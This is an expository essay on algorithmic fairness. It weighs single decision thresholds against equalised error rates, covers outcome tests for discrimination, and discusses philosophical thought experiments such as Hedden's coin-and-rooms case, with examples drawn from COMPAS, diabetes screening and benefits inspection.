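With a cut-off of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. Asian Americans with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test, and white Americans with a 1.2% risk would be tested when it isn't worthwhile. This would make both groups worse off, and because there are enough tests for everyone, the tests that Asian Americans miss would not benefit anyone else.

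In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) calculated false negative rates using the same survey but a different sample. With a single cut-off of 1.5%, screening would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%, but would cause the same two kinds of harm.

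Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that when everyone agrees on the costs and benefits, and risk varies smoothly within each group, the best policy is a single cut-off. They also prove that this policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates for almost every combination of risk distributions. "Almost every" means that if the distributions were drawn at random, the probability of exactly equal rates would be zero. The theorem therefore does not show that the gap is large or that much would be lost by closing it, which can only be determined by looking at particular cases.

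The diabetes example is also unusually favourable to the critics. The patient who gives up an hour for the test is the same person who benefits from early treatment, so a departure from the best cut-off harms that patient and helps no one. In a benefits inspection, the claimant bears the burden and the taxpayer gets the money back. In police searches and detention before trial, the person searched or detained bears the burden and the public gains any added safety. A single cut-off still minimises total loss in those settings, given the agreed weights, but equalising the rates can help some people while harming others, so the argument that everybody loses does not apply.

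### When the goals compete

Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore also consider decisions with several goals. They simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Applicants from one racial group had lower average preparation and test scores because they had received fewer educational opportunities. The admissions committee wanted students who were likely to graduate and also wanted more students from that group, but its members disagreed about how much of one goal to give up for the other.

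For each of five definitions of fairness, every admissions policy that satisfied the definition was worse than some other possible policy that would have given the college a class both better prepared and more diverse. Two of the definitions, in the form the simulation used, required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their scores. The paper's main text plots the losses but does not give numbers for them.

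A theorem extends the finding to almost every distribution of applicants. It covers three kinds of definition:

- Counterfactual equalised odds requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness requires equal rates among applicants who are alike both in how they would fare if admitted and in how they would fare if rejected, and in some chosen background facts.
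- Path-specific fairness forbids race to affect the decision through channels that the designer considers illegitimate, such as access to test coaching. Counterfactual fairness, which forbids any effect of race, is a special case.

An appendix gives a similar result for ordinary equalised odds. The theorem does not cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the metrics auditors use most. It also does not cover counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that equal shares of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a separate result against that metric for some common cases, including their college example.

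An efficient policy admits the most promising applicants in each group, so with two groups the college has two cut-offs to choose. Once it has chosen one, the number of places determines the other. Demographic parity determines the remaining choice, and the result can be efficient. Equalised odds imposes two conditions on that one choice, so a pair of cut-offs can satisfy both only by coincidence. Otherwise, satisfying them means rejecting some applicants in favour of less promising ones from the same group.

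Efficient policies in this model can set a different cut-off for each group, so the argument does not support using a single cut-off in every case. The model also includes options that American colleges may no longer have, because the Supreme Court barred explicit consideration of race in admissions in 2023. A policy in the model counts as worse on every goal even if the difference is one student.

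Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied a hospital programme that gives extra help to patients with complex needs, using a synthetic data set that closely follows the records of some 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients. The programme had places for 2% of them. An algorithm that picked the patients most likely to have high medical costs enrolled 758 who did have high costs, and 205 of all those enrolled were Black. After an adjustment to equalise the false negative rates, it enrolled 747 high-cost patients and only 113 Black patients. Black patients in the data were more likely to have high costs, so the unadjusted algorithm missed a smaller share of high-cost Black patients than of high-cost white patients, and equalising the rates meant raising the threshold for Black patients.

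Equalising error rates only when the minority group has the higher rate can bring more of that group into a programme. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs and higher error rates, and equalising the rates increased the number of Black women in the programme. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that there is no obvious reason to stop where the rates match, since a hospital that wants to enrol more Black patients can choose among many policies. Cost is also a doubtful proxy for medical need.

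Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with \$10,000 for rides to court, where 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates coming up. Missing a court date can lead to arrest. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Vouchers that maximise attendance bring 730 more people to court, and about 30% of the vouchers go to Black residents. Splitting the vouchers equally brings 710 more. Of 144 Americans surveyed about such a city, only 19% wanted to maximise attendance. The most common choice was to match the make-up of the population, which here is demographic parity, and many others wanted to give Black residents more than half. This gives some support for parity as a goal that people hold when they can see the trade-off, but not for imposing parity before anyone has worked out the trade-off.

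### Outcome tests

Researchers had already encountered infra-marginality when they tested human decisions for discrimination. One such test, the benchmark test, compares decision rates between groups after adjusting for relevant differences. For example, an analyst might compare how often a bank lends to Black and white applicants with the same income and credit score. But the bank may have known something relevant that the analyst does not. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed looking at the results of the decisions instead. If the Black borrowers whom a bank accepts repay more often than the white ones, the bank has probably held Black applicants to a higher standard.

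This outcome test compares success rates among the people selected, as predictive parity does for an algorithm. Northpointe in effect defended COMPAS by arguing that it passed this test. But a success rate is an average over everyone above the cut-off, including people far above it. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give an example in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and 71% of borrowers in one group and 64% in the other repay. An analyst using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the bank had set a higher bar for the first group.

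The benefits agency avoided this problem only because everyone above its cut-off had the same score. Suppose that 100 of the 500 people in group A with a score of 0.4 had a score of 0.9 instead. Half of the visits in A would then find an overpayment, compared with 40% in B. The agency would seem to inspect people in B on weaker suspicion, although its cut-off was still 0.3 for both groups. Equal precision is therefore no better evidence of equal treatment than equal error rates.

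The threshold test is meant to estimate the cut-offs themselves. Simoiu and colleagues in 2017 and Pierson and colleagues in 2018 fitted a statistical model to both the decisions and their results to estimate the distribution of risk in each group and the cut-off that the decision-makers applied to it. Gaebler and Goel object that the estimates depend on the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. The agency's figures for group A, where it visits 50% of people and finds an overpayment in 40% of visits, illustrate the problem. They fit a cut-off of 0.3 if everyone above it has a risk of 0.4, but they fit a cut-off of 0.2 equally well if the risks of the people visited are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. An analyst has to assume something about the shape of the distribution to choose between these cut-offs.

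Gaebler and Goel propose combining the benchmark and outcome tests. Their robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group of borrowers only if the bank accepts them less often and those it accepts repay more often. The test uses only decision rates and success rates, without adjusting for other facts. They prove that when both conditions hold, the bank must have applied a stricter cut-off to that group, provided that the risk distributions have a monotone likelihood ratio.

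The proof rules out the alternative. Under that condition, one group has generally higher chances of repayment than the other. If both face the same cut-off, the bank accepts the stronger group at least as often, and its accepted members repay at least as often. A single cut-off therefore cannot give a group both a lower acceptance rate and a higher repayment rate among its accepted members. Lowering the cut-off for the group that gets fewer loans cannot produce that combination either. In the altered inspection example, the agency visits group A more often and also finds more overpayments there per visit, so the test is correctly inconclusive.

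Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about online loans, law students' chances of passing the bar exam, COMPAS scores and police searches, and found that it held approximately in all four. They had to estimate the risks from incomplete data, such as repayment among people who had received loans. In simulations using the estimated risk distributions, when the robust test gave a result, it was nearly always correct, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the decision-makers had favoured.

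They then applied it to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. Because a search is a burden, the signs reverse, and the test indicates discrimination if officers search a group more often and find contraband less often. It indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the other cases. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people, which conflicts with most research on American policing.

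The robust test can give the wrong result when decision-makers can judge risk much more easily in one group than in another. In another of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank with a single cut-off lends to 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination because the risks in the second group are more spread out. The test also detects less discrimination when base rates are far apart, and an inconclusive result may mean either that there is none or that the test missed it. But it needs only numbers that many agencies already publish or could publish, and it gives an auditor better evidence than a gap in precision does.

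### What the argument assumes

The analysis so far assumes that the risk scores are accurate. If they are not, one cut-off on the score can amount to different cut-offs on actual risk for different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with a diabetes model that leaves out race. The model underestimates the risk of Asian patients and overestimates that of white patients, so a cut-off of 1.5% on the score works like a cut-off of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. COMPAS leaves out gender, and in Broward County about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men, so a court that treats everyone with a 7 alike is stricter with women.

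*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Barman and colleagues, 2019) measures how far a system departs from a single cut-off by the share of people whose decision would change if the cut-off applied to their true risk. The agency would score zero. If it raised group B's false positive rate, it would score 12%, because of the 2,000 people, it would then visit 240 whom the cut-off would spare. In the paper's experiments, more accurate systems came closer to a single cut-off, and group fairness constraints pushed systems away from it. Nobody observes true risk, and to estimate it well an agency needs an objective record of the outcome and a representative sample of people. Without those, Biswas and colleagues concede, their measure "remains a theoretical concept". Past decisions often determine whose outcomes an agency sees, so its sample may not be representative.

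Checking calibration does not solve this problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who tend to live in postal districts with more defaults. Within each district, Black and white applicants default equally often. The bank scores people by district alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated, because applicants with the same score default at the same rate whatever their race. But the bank can turn down nearly all Black applicants, including many who would have qualified on their own records. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Careless use of data can do similar damage. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues blurred the age and weight data for Asian patients, the diabetes scores stayed calibrated but moved closer to the average, and the share of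 Asian patients above the cut-off rose from 81% to 97%.

Error rates are more useful here than their critics allow. An equal opportunity check would catch the redlining bank, because it refuses loans to creditworthy Black applicants far more often than to creditworthy white ones. The blurred diabetes scores would also raise the false positive rate for Asian patients. But the check would also flag an honest bank with accurate scores if base rates differed between groups, so the auditor still has to find out what information the bank had and whether it used it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues endorse comparing error rates for speech recognition and for software that classifies faces, since there is little reason to expect one group's speech or faces to be inherently harder to recognise. They cite a finding that speech recognition systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white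 ones.

The case for a single cut-off also depends on people agreeing where it should be and on mistakes harming everyone equally. If a needless inspection does more harm to a family with no savings, the best cut-off for that family is higher. Economists express such differences with welfare weights. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept the principle and suggest that a court might use a different cut-off for detaining a single parent than for detaining someone without children.

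In a more sweeping reply, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, an unedited conference draft, that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One argument is that metrics such as equalised odds already include accuracy, because they compare how accurate a system is in different groups. That does not follow, because the agency became less accurate when it equalised its false positive rates by making 216 more mistakes about honest people in group B.

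Cofone's main argument is stronger. Accuracy is always accuracy about some chosen variable, which may be a poor stand-in for what matters. A change that makes a system fairer can therefore seem to reduce accuracy only because people are measuring the wrong thing. For example, if accuracy means the share of correct decisions, the agency gets 72.5% right with its cut-off but would get 79.5% right by inspecting nobody. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also stress that predicting a bad target can make an algorithm unjust, so the disagreement is narrower than Cofone's title suggests. They would replace the target and then use the most accurate scores available. Once the target and the information are fixed, though, a binding constraint cannot improve on the best policy without it.

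The agency's information can improve. Suppose it learns from payroll records that half of the 500 people in group A with a score of 0.4 have a risk of 0.7 and the other half a risk of 0.1. It then visits only the 250 at higher risk. The false positive rate in A drops from 40% to 10%, below B's rate, and the weighted total of mistakes in A, using the agency's own weights, falls from 417 to 250. Fairness by this metric and accuracy improve together, as Hardt and colleagues hoped when they advised looking for better data before adjusting the output.

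Statisticians have begun to test whether such improvements are possible. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to tell whether an organisation could reduce an algorithm's disparate impact without giving up accuracy or profit. The question matters in American law, which prohibits only unjustified disparities. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) defines a "less discriminatory alternative" as another algorithm that is at least as accurate for both groups and divides the errors between them more fairly, and proposes a test for whether one exists. With accurate scores and no new information, the agency's cut-off has no such alternative, since any other rule would increase the total harm from errors in at least one group.

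These tests require outcome data, but an agency that inspects only people above its cut-off never learns which of the others were overpaid. It can calculate its precision but neither of its error rates. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adapts the test for a less discriminatory alternative so that it can be used on records with such gaps. An agency can also fill some of the gaps by inspecting a small random sample of people below the cut-off.

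## Thought experiments on whether unequal rates are unfair

The benefits agency applied one cut-off to everyone, and its false positive rates differed because risk was distributed differently in the two groups. Someone could accept this and still think the gap wrongs the honest claimants in group A. Philosophers test such claims by inventing a case in which nothing unfair happens and checking the rates. If the rates still differ, fairness does not require them to be equal. One case is enough, however artificial, because a requirement of fairness would have to hold in every case.

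### People, coins and rooms

The best-known case comes from *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person in a population receives a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and a separate lottery sends them to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

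Hedden calls this algorithm perfectly fair, and that seems right. It ignores the rooms, the label is the only relevant information, and no other method would predict better on average.

Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose also that the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads, as does 1 of the 8 labelled 0.125. In room B, 6 of the 10 coins labelled 0.6 land heads, as do 4 of the 10 labelled 0.4.

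| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Precision | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The two rooms have the same base rate, yet the algorithm violates ten of the eleven fairness criteria that Hedden lists from the literature. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because its score is the coin's actual chance of landing heads. This is another case of infra-marginality, since most coins in room A are heavily weighted and easy to predict, while those in room B are nearly even. The equal base rates matter because the impossibility proofs had made unequal base rates look like the source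 of the problem.

The algorithm could equalise the error rates only by making its predictions in room A less accurate, because its predictions in room B are already as accurate as the labels allow. It would add the fewest errors by predicting heads for only 63% of the people in A with a 0.75 coin, picked by lottery, and for 30% of those with a 0.125 coin. Errors in room A would still double from four to eight on average, and nobody in room B would gain.

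The argument extends from coins to any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and any calibrated algorithm that predicts it. Suppose past injustice shaped the facts the algorithm uses, and we send people to two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms. There is unfairness in the background, but the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

Hedden concludes that none of the eleven criteria, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for fairness. The argument for calibration is that if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance in one group and a 50% chance in another, users would have to know a person's group to interpret the score, which looks like treating people differently because of their group. But calibration can conflict with the idea that a fair algorithm must ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in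 room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. A calibrated score then has to depend on the room. Hedden would be inclined to accept this and give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

Hedden's conclusion mainly concerns predictions, and an agency can put a fair prediction to unfair use. Hedden compares this to a city that wants to charge drivers for using busy roads but worries about poor commuters. The city could keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. Likewise, a court could keep an accurate score and change the threshold for detention, or the government could reform criminal justice. Where such changes are politically impossible, Hedden accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm. A violation of one of the other ten criteria may still be evidence of unfairness, but the strength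 of that evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

Hedden also admits that the rooms are unlike races or sexes, since they have no history of oppression and do not influence anyone's coin. Because a lottery assigns people to rooms, the two rooms are unlikely to have very different mixes of coins unless they are small. With 10,000 people in each, the mixes would be nearly the same, and so would the error rates. The gap in error rates between Broward County's 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants did not come from an unlucky draw. Hedden's conclusion still stands, because a requirement of fairness would have to hold in small rooms too. But the case does not help explain a large gap in a large population.

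### Who has a complaint

A counterexample shows that a gap can be harmless but doesn't explain why. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that it can be harmless because a false positive rate does not measure the risk anyone actually faces.

In one example, every final paper in a course deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In each section, one in five of the grader's Bs goes to a paper that deserved an A. The grader gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them mistaken, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them mistaken. If a B counts as the flag, the false positive rate is 2 in 20, or 10%, in section 1, and 4 in 10, or 40%, in section 2.

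Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that students who wrote A papers in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert was unlucky but has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. The same grader would have read the same paper by the same standard, and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. If the grader had been harsher in section 1, giving 12 Bs there of which 3 were mistakes, the false positive rate in section 1 would have been 15%, still far below section 2's 40%, but Filbert would have had reason to prefer section 2.

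Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate gives a group's members no reason to prefer belonging to another group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on that rate, and if nobody has such a complaint, the rate does not make the procedure unfair.

The step about preferences is easy to accept for Filbert, because his section did not affect what he wrote. It is less secure for race. A Black defendant in Broward County might have had fewer arrests on record if they had grown up white there, and so might have reason to prefer that. Long has to hold the record fixed and change only the group. But this defendant's complaint is about how the record came about, and it would remain even if the error rates were equal.

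Long adds that following the metric can lead to bad decisions. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, and equalising the rates would mean setting a higher risk threshold for them. Some would miss out on cash that white defendants at the same risk received. Anyone who thinks unequal rates are unfair in themselves must accept that there is at least some reason of fairness to do this.

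Long suggests that the metric appeals to so many people because they confuse two situations. In the first, a caving trip is safe only for people under six feet tall, everyone knows which 150 people qualify, and there are 120 places. Each eligible person should then have the same one-in-five chance of missing out, whatever their sex. The share of eligible people left out is the false positive rate, so fairness does require it to be equal for men and women. In the second, a court does not know which defendants would stay out of trouble and can only respond to the evidence about each one.

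Long thinks false positive rates can matter indirectly. Needless detention may do more harm to each family when it is already common in the neighbourhood, and outsiders may think worse of a community because many of its members are in jail. Both are reasons to treat a false positive as more harmful for that group and so to raise its threshold. Because these reasons depend on the harm done, an auditor would need evidence of that harm as well as the rates.

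### Replies to the coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi object that Hedden's coin case has little to do with machine learning. As Hertweck (2023) summarises the argument, someone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but nobody can do this with a person. A credit model predicts one borrower's behaviour from the records of other borrowers, which raises moral questions that a labelled coin does not. They accept that Hedden's argument is correct for coins but hold that equal error rates could still be a requirement for systems that generalise from some people to others.

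Fleisher answers with a version of the case in which a factory makes the coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same bias, and the labels come from tossing other coins in the batch. The algorithm now bases its predictions on the behaviour of other coins, and those predictions decide who receives a scarce good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. The error rates still differ between the rooms, but there is still nothing unfair about it. This answer seems right, because using evidence from similar coins does not make the rooms relevant. Hertweck also claims only that the criteria could be necessary for such systems, which does not show that they are.

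Another defence keeps equalised odds but changes what counts as an error. The usual metric judges each decision by what the person went on to do, while the revised one judges it by whether the person qualified for the favourable decision at the time. If low risk qualifies a defendant for release, then a court that releases a low-risk defendant makes no error, even if the police later arrest that defendant. Fairness then requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of a favourable decision. On this version, the coin algorithm makes no errors in either room, because it correctly identifies every coin that favours heads.

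Auditors cannot compute the revised metric. ProPublica could count arrests, but nobody has a list of the defendants' true risks. The revision also helps less when the outcome is already settled. An overpayment has either happened or not by the time the inspector sets out, so each claimant is already either honest or not. Honest people in group A are still more likely to get a visit, so the agency fails the revised test as well.

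Hedden's case can be adjusted to match by tossing all the coins first and hiding the results under cups. Whether someone has heads is then settled before the algorithm makes its prediction, but the algorithm still sees only the labels, and the error rates differ as before. It is hard to see how tossing the coins earlier could make the procedure unfair. A defender of equal error rates could answer that the room lottery gave everyone the same chance beforehand, whereas race is not assigned by lottery.

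The remaining disagreement is about evidence. Long thinks a procedure is fair if it responds properly to the evidence about each person. Defenders of the revised criterion think such a procedure can still be unfair to people because the evidence about them is misleading, even if officials do their best with it. They add that poverty and exclusion tend to produce misleading evidence against people who qualify, for example when a court counts a lack of job opportunities as a sign of danger.

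### Error ratios as a warning

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) applies the distinction between what to believe and what to do to the COMPAS dispute. Northpointe's measure, equal precision, concerns how confident a judge should be that a person with a high score will reoffend. But a decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A paediatrician recommended rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house, although the chance of infection was tiny, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake differ.

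Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, to see how a system balances the two kinds of mistake. By ProPublica's figures, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. At first sight, the courts seem to worry more about missing dangerous people than about jailing harmless ones when the defendant is Black, and the reverse when the defendant is white. A law that openly set a lower standard of proof for Black defendants would clearly discriminate.

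Hellman then concedes that this appearance is misleading. A rule such as "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer" applies to people with the same amount of evidence against them, whereas error rates cover everyone, including people with far more or far less. In the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm used the same rule in both.

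Hellman still thinks that when the ratios differ between groups and one group has a history of mistreatment, there is extra reason to check the data. Arrest records, for example, reflect policing as well as crime. In a 1970s court case, Oklahoma used drunk-driving statistics to defend a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because the police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. Accurate data can raise a different worry, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. If victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend and a parole board keeps them in prison longer for that reason, the board has its facts right, but it gives them a new burden because of an earlier wrong.

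Unequal base rates alone would give a reason to check the records, but error rates also reflect how much a group's base rate burdens its blameless members. That burden depends on how well the system can tell them apart from others. When the benefits agency got payroll data, the false positive rate in group A fell from 40% to 10% while the base rate stayed at 25%. Hellman also sees greater accuracy as the most promising remedy, and argues that American law gives designers more room than they assume to use race inside an algorithm to decide which other facts are informative.

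### Whether fairness requires calibration

Long agrees with Hedden about calibration, provided the decision thresholds are right. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and a court detains everyone who scores 8. A Black defendant with that score then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The court is in effect unknowingly detaining Black defendants at a lower risk of rearrest.

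In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen tests this view with a hiring example. A job attracts 500 men and 500 women. Past discrimination kept most of the women from gaining the experience they needed, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges each application without regard to sex, and it correctly identifies 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

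| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and the committee agrees | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but the committee deems them qualified | 32 | 48 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 84% | 27% |

The same verdict from the committee means something very different for men and for women, so the verdicts are not calibrated. Researchers usually test for discrimination in hiring by sending out identical applications under men's and women's names, and they would find none here. Correcting the verdicts would mean favouring men. If the committee gave every man a few extra points, its verdicts might still be less reliable for women than for men. Lippert-Rasmussen finds it absurd that men could then go on complaining of bias while enjoying the advantage.

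Long's own argument seems to support this. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected would have had the same 10% chance of being accepted if he had been a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were one. Lippert-Rasmussen then asks whether sentencing differs from hiring in a way that would make calibration matter in sentencing. Sentencing uses software instead of a committee, imposes a punishment instead of giving a benefit, and is done by a state instead of a private employer, but he finds that none of these differences is a good explanation. He proposes, with less confidence than he has in the puzzle itself, that a lack of calibration is unfair unless it merely reflects different base rates.

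The hiring case is a real problem for anyone who treats calibration as an absolute requirement. It raises the same issue as the unlabelled coins, because the committee would have to use sex as evidence to be calibrated. Hedden is inclined to allow that, but many people who accept it for coins will object to it for jobs. Yet the reasoning behind a single cut-off implies that the committee is lenient with women, since it puts forward women with a 27% chance of being qualified alongside men with an 84% chance. Both reactions have some merit, and the case does not settle which should give way. It does separate two kinds of miscalibration. In Long's court, the score exaggerates the risk of people in one group. In the hiring case, the committee reads every application the same way, and the miscalibration comes from what the applications leave out.

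### Disparities as evidence

Fleisher takes the counterexamples as a reason to change the question, because every metric has them, including calibration. A city where Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint might give every house the maximum score of 10, because removing paint is cheap and lead poisoning is terrible for children. A score of 10 then means a higher chance of lead in a Black family's house than in a white family's, but nobody has a complaint. (Hedden could reply that this 10 is a recommendation rather than a prediction.) Fleisher also cites a case by the philosopher Eva, in which an insurer's scores treat young and old drivers alike but look miscalibrated once someone divides the drivers further by credit rating.

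In other cases, being flagged helps people instead of harming them. In one by Castro, officials give free anger-management counselling to defendants predicted to be at high risk of violence. Men have a higher false positive rate than women, so a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women get counselling, and this seems fine. A college that scores Black applicants generously to make up for past injustice also violates calibration, because at any given score they are less likely to graduate than white applicants. Fleisher regards this as fair, while granting that affirmative action is controversial. Readers who disagree can reject this counterexample and still accept the others.

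Equal rates do not guarantee fairness either. The redlining bank discriminated even though its scores were calibrated. A college could admit white applicants on careful predictions and Black applicants at random, and its error rates for the two groups could still match by chance. In Castro's counselling case, officials could equalise the false positive rates by lowering the risk threshold for women, but some women would then be labelled "high risk" only because men commit more violence.

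Fleisher proposes that meeting or violating a metric is potential evidence about fairness, which further facts can cancel or outweigh. Similarly, a fingerprint on a murder weapon is evidence of guilt even though murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can own knives. To use a metric this way, auditors first settle which moral considerations matter in the setting and what they know about its causes and history. Then they work out what results a fair system would produce there and compare those with the actual results. If the two differ, the auditors have a reason to investigate, because the system may be unfair or they may have misunderstood the setting.

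On this account, a gap is evidence of unfairness only if it is more likely to appear in an unfair system than in a fair one. Suppose one in five systems of some kind is unfair. If nine in ten unfair systems have a gap, and six in ten fair ones do too, then finding a gap raises the probability of unfairness from 20% to only 27%. If just one in ten fair systems has a gap, the probability rises to 69%. The coin thought experiment shows that some fair systems have gaps, but estimating these proportions requires data on real systems and how they came to be. Where base rates differ, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved, a calibrated score that predicts imperfectly cannot also be balanced between the groups, so an imbalance alone is weak evidence of unfairness.

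Background knowledge can cancel a piece of evidence. Suppose a lender offers a score that helps people judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score of this kind should mean the same for Black and white users, so miscalibration would be a warning sign. But if the groups repay at different rates, an auditor should expect even a fair score to have unequal false positive rates, so finding them is not evidence of unfairness. In other settings, one piece of evidence outweighs another. Fleisher thinks that COMPAS's calibration is some evidence of fairness, but that its unequal false positive rates count for more because the issue at stake is who is jailed needlessly.

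Hedden could accept that something is wrong in Broward County. Hedden and Fleisher disagree partly because they are judging different things. Hedden evaluates the algorithm, while Fleisher evaluates the whole arrangement of policing, courts and software, and regards unequal rates of rearrest as themselves a sign of injustice. Base rates account for most of the COMPAS gap, so the gap is weak evidence against the scoring formula. It may be much stronger evidence of injustice in the society that produced the arrest records, though the records alone would have raised the same suspicion.

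A rival view holds that metrics are real requirements, each in its own setting. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, by Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, derives this view from the principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects whatever their group. A conference presentation of the principle, *Fair equality of chances*, explains that it amounts to equalised odds when the true outcome justifies unequal treatment and the decision is the benefit, and to predictive parity when the decision justifies unequal treatment and the outcome is the benefit.

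Fleisher objects that there are counterexamples within each setting too. Loi and colleagues hold that fairness requires equal error rates when a school gives cash to pupils at risk of dropping out. Fleisher imagines the same school choosing to give more help to Black pupils to make up for past wrongs. The false positive rate for Black pupils rises, and the programme still seems fair. Loi and colleagues could answer that the school's aim changes which features justify unequal treatment, so the case is consistent with their principle. But then an auditor who sees only the rates cannot tell whether the school has met that principle, which in practice is close to Fleisher's position.

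If a metric is evidence of unfairness, adjusting scores to equalise it can distort the evidence without making anything fairer. Broward County could equalise its false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores, but black defendants' scores would stay the same and more white defendants would be jailed unnecessarily. Fleisher calls this "news management" and compares it to a practice in a Terry Pratchett novel, where people's heads are hit with hammers until the bumps indicate intelligence. Adjusting scores does help when it removes the cause of the disparity. For example, if poor training data make a score overstate one group's risk, recalibrating the score corrects that error.

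## Economic models that compare fairness metrics with welfare

Most of the thought experiments took the algorithm's aim as given and tested whether it treated people fairly in pursuing that aim. Welfare economics ranks policies by how well off they leave people. A welfare economist would want to know how an inspection affects a household, which households are inspected, and why the benefits agency looks for people it has overpaid but not for people it has underpaid.

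Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used this approach to criticise the fairness metrics. Their model is easy to restate in terms of the benefits agency.

### Merit as the decision-maker defines it

In the model, a decision-maker chooses for each person whether to act (W = 1) or not (W = 0), for example by hiring an applicant. M is the person's "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity or whether a defendant is rearrested, and c is the cost of acting. The decision-maker wants to maximize the average of W × (M − c). M is unknown in advance, so the decision-maker predicts it from recorded facts and acts whenever the prediction is above c. The agency's threshold rule is the case where M = 1 for an overpayment and c = 0.3.

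The model also has a variable Y for the outcome that matters to the person affected, such as income or days in jail. Predictive parity and equalised odds compare W with M across groups and do not involve Y.

Suppose an employer could see exactly which applicants were qualified and hired only those. Precision would be 100% in every group and both error rates would be zero. In the earlier hiring example, 180 of 500 men and 20 of 500 women were qualified, so this employer would hire 36% of the men and 4% of the women and still satisfy predictive parity and equalised odds. Kasy and Abebe conclude that these metrics count a perfectly informed employer who cares only about profit as fair by definition. The metrics can register a problem only if the employer gives up profit to indulge a prejudice, measures merit wrongly or predicts it imperfectly. (Demographic parity is the exception.)

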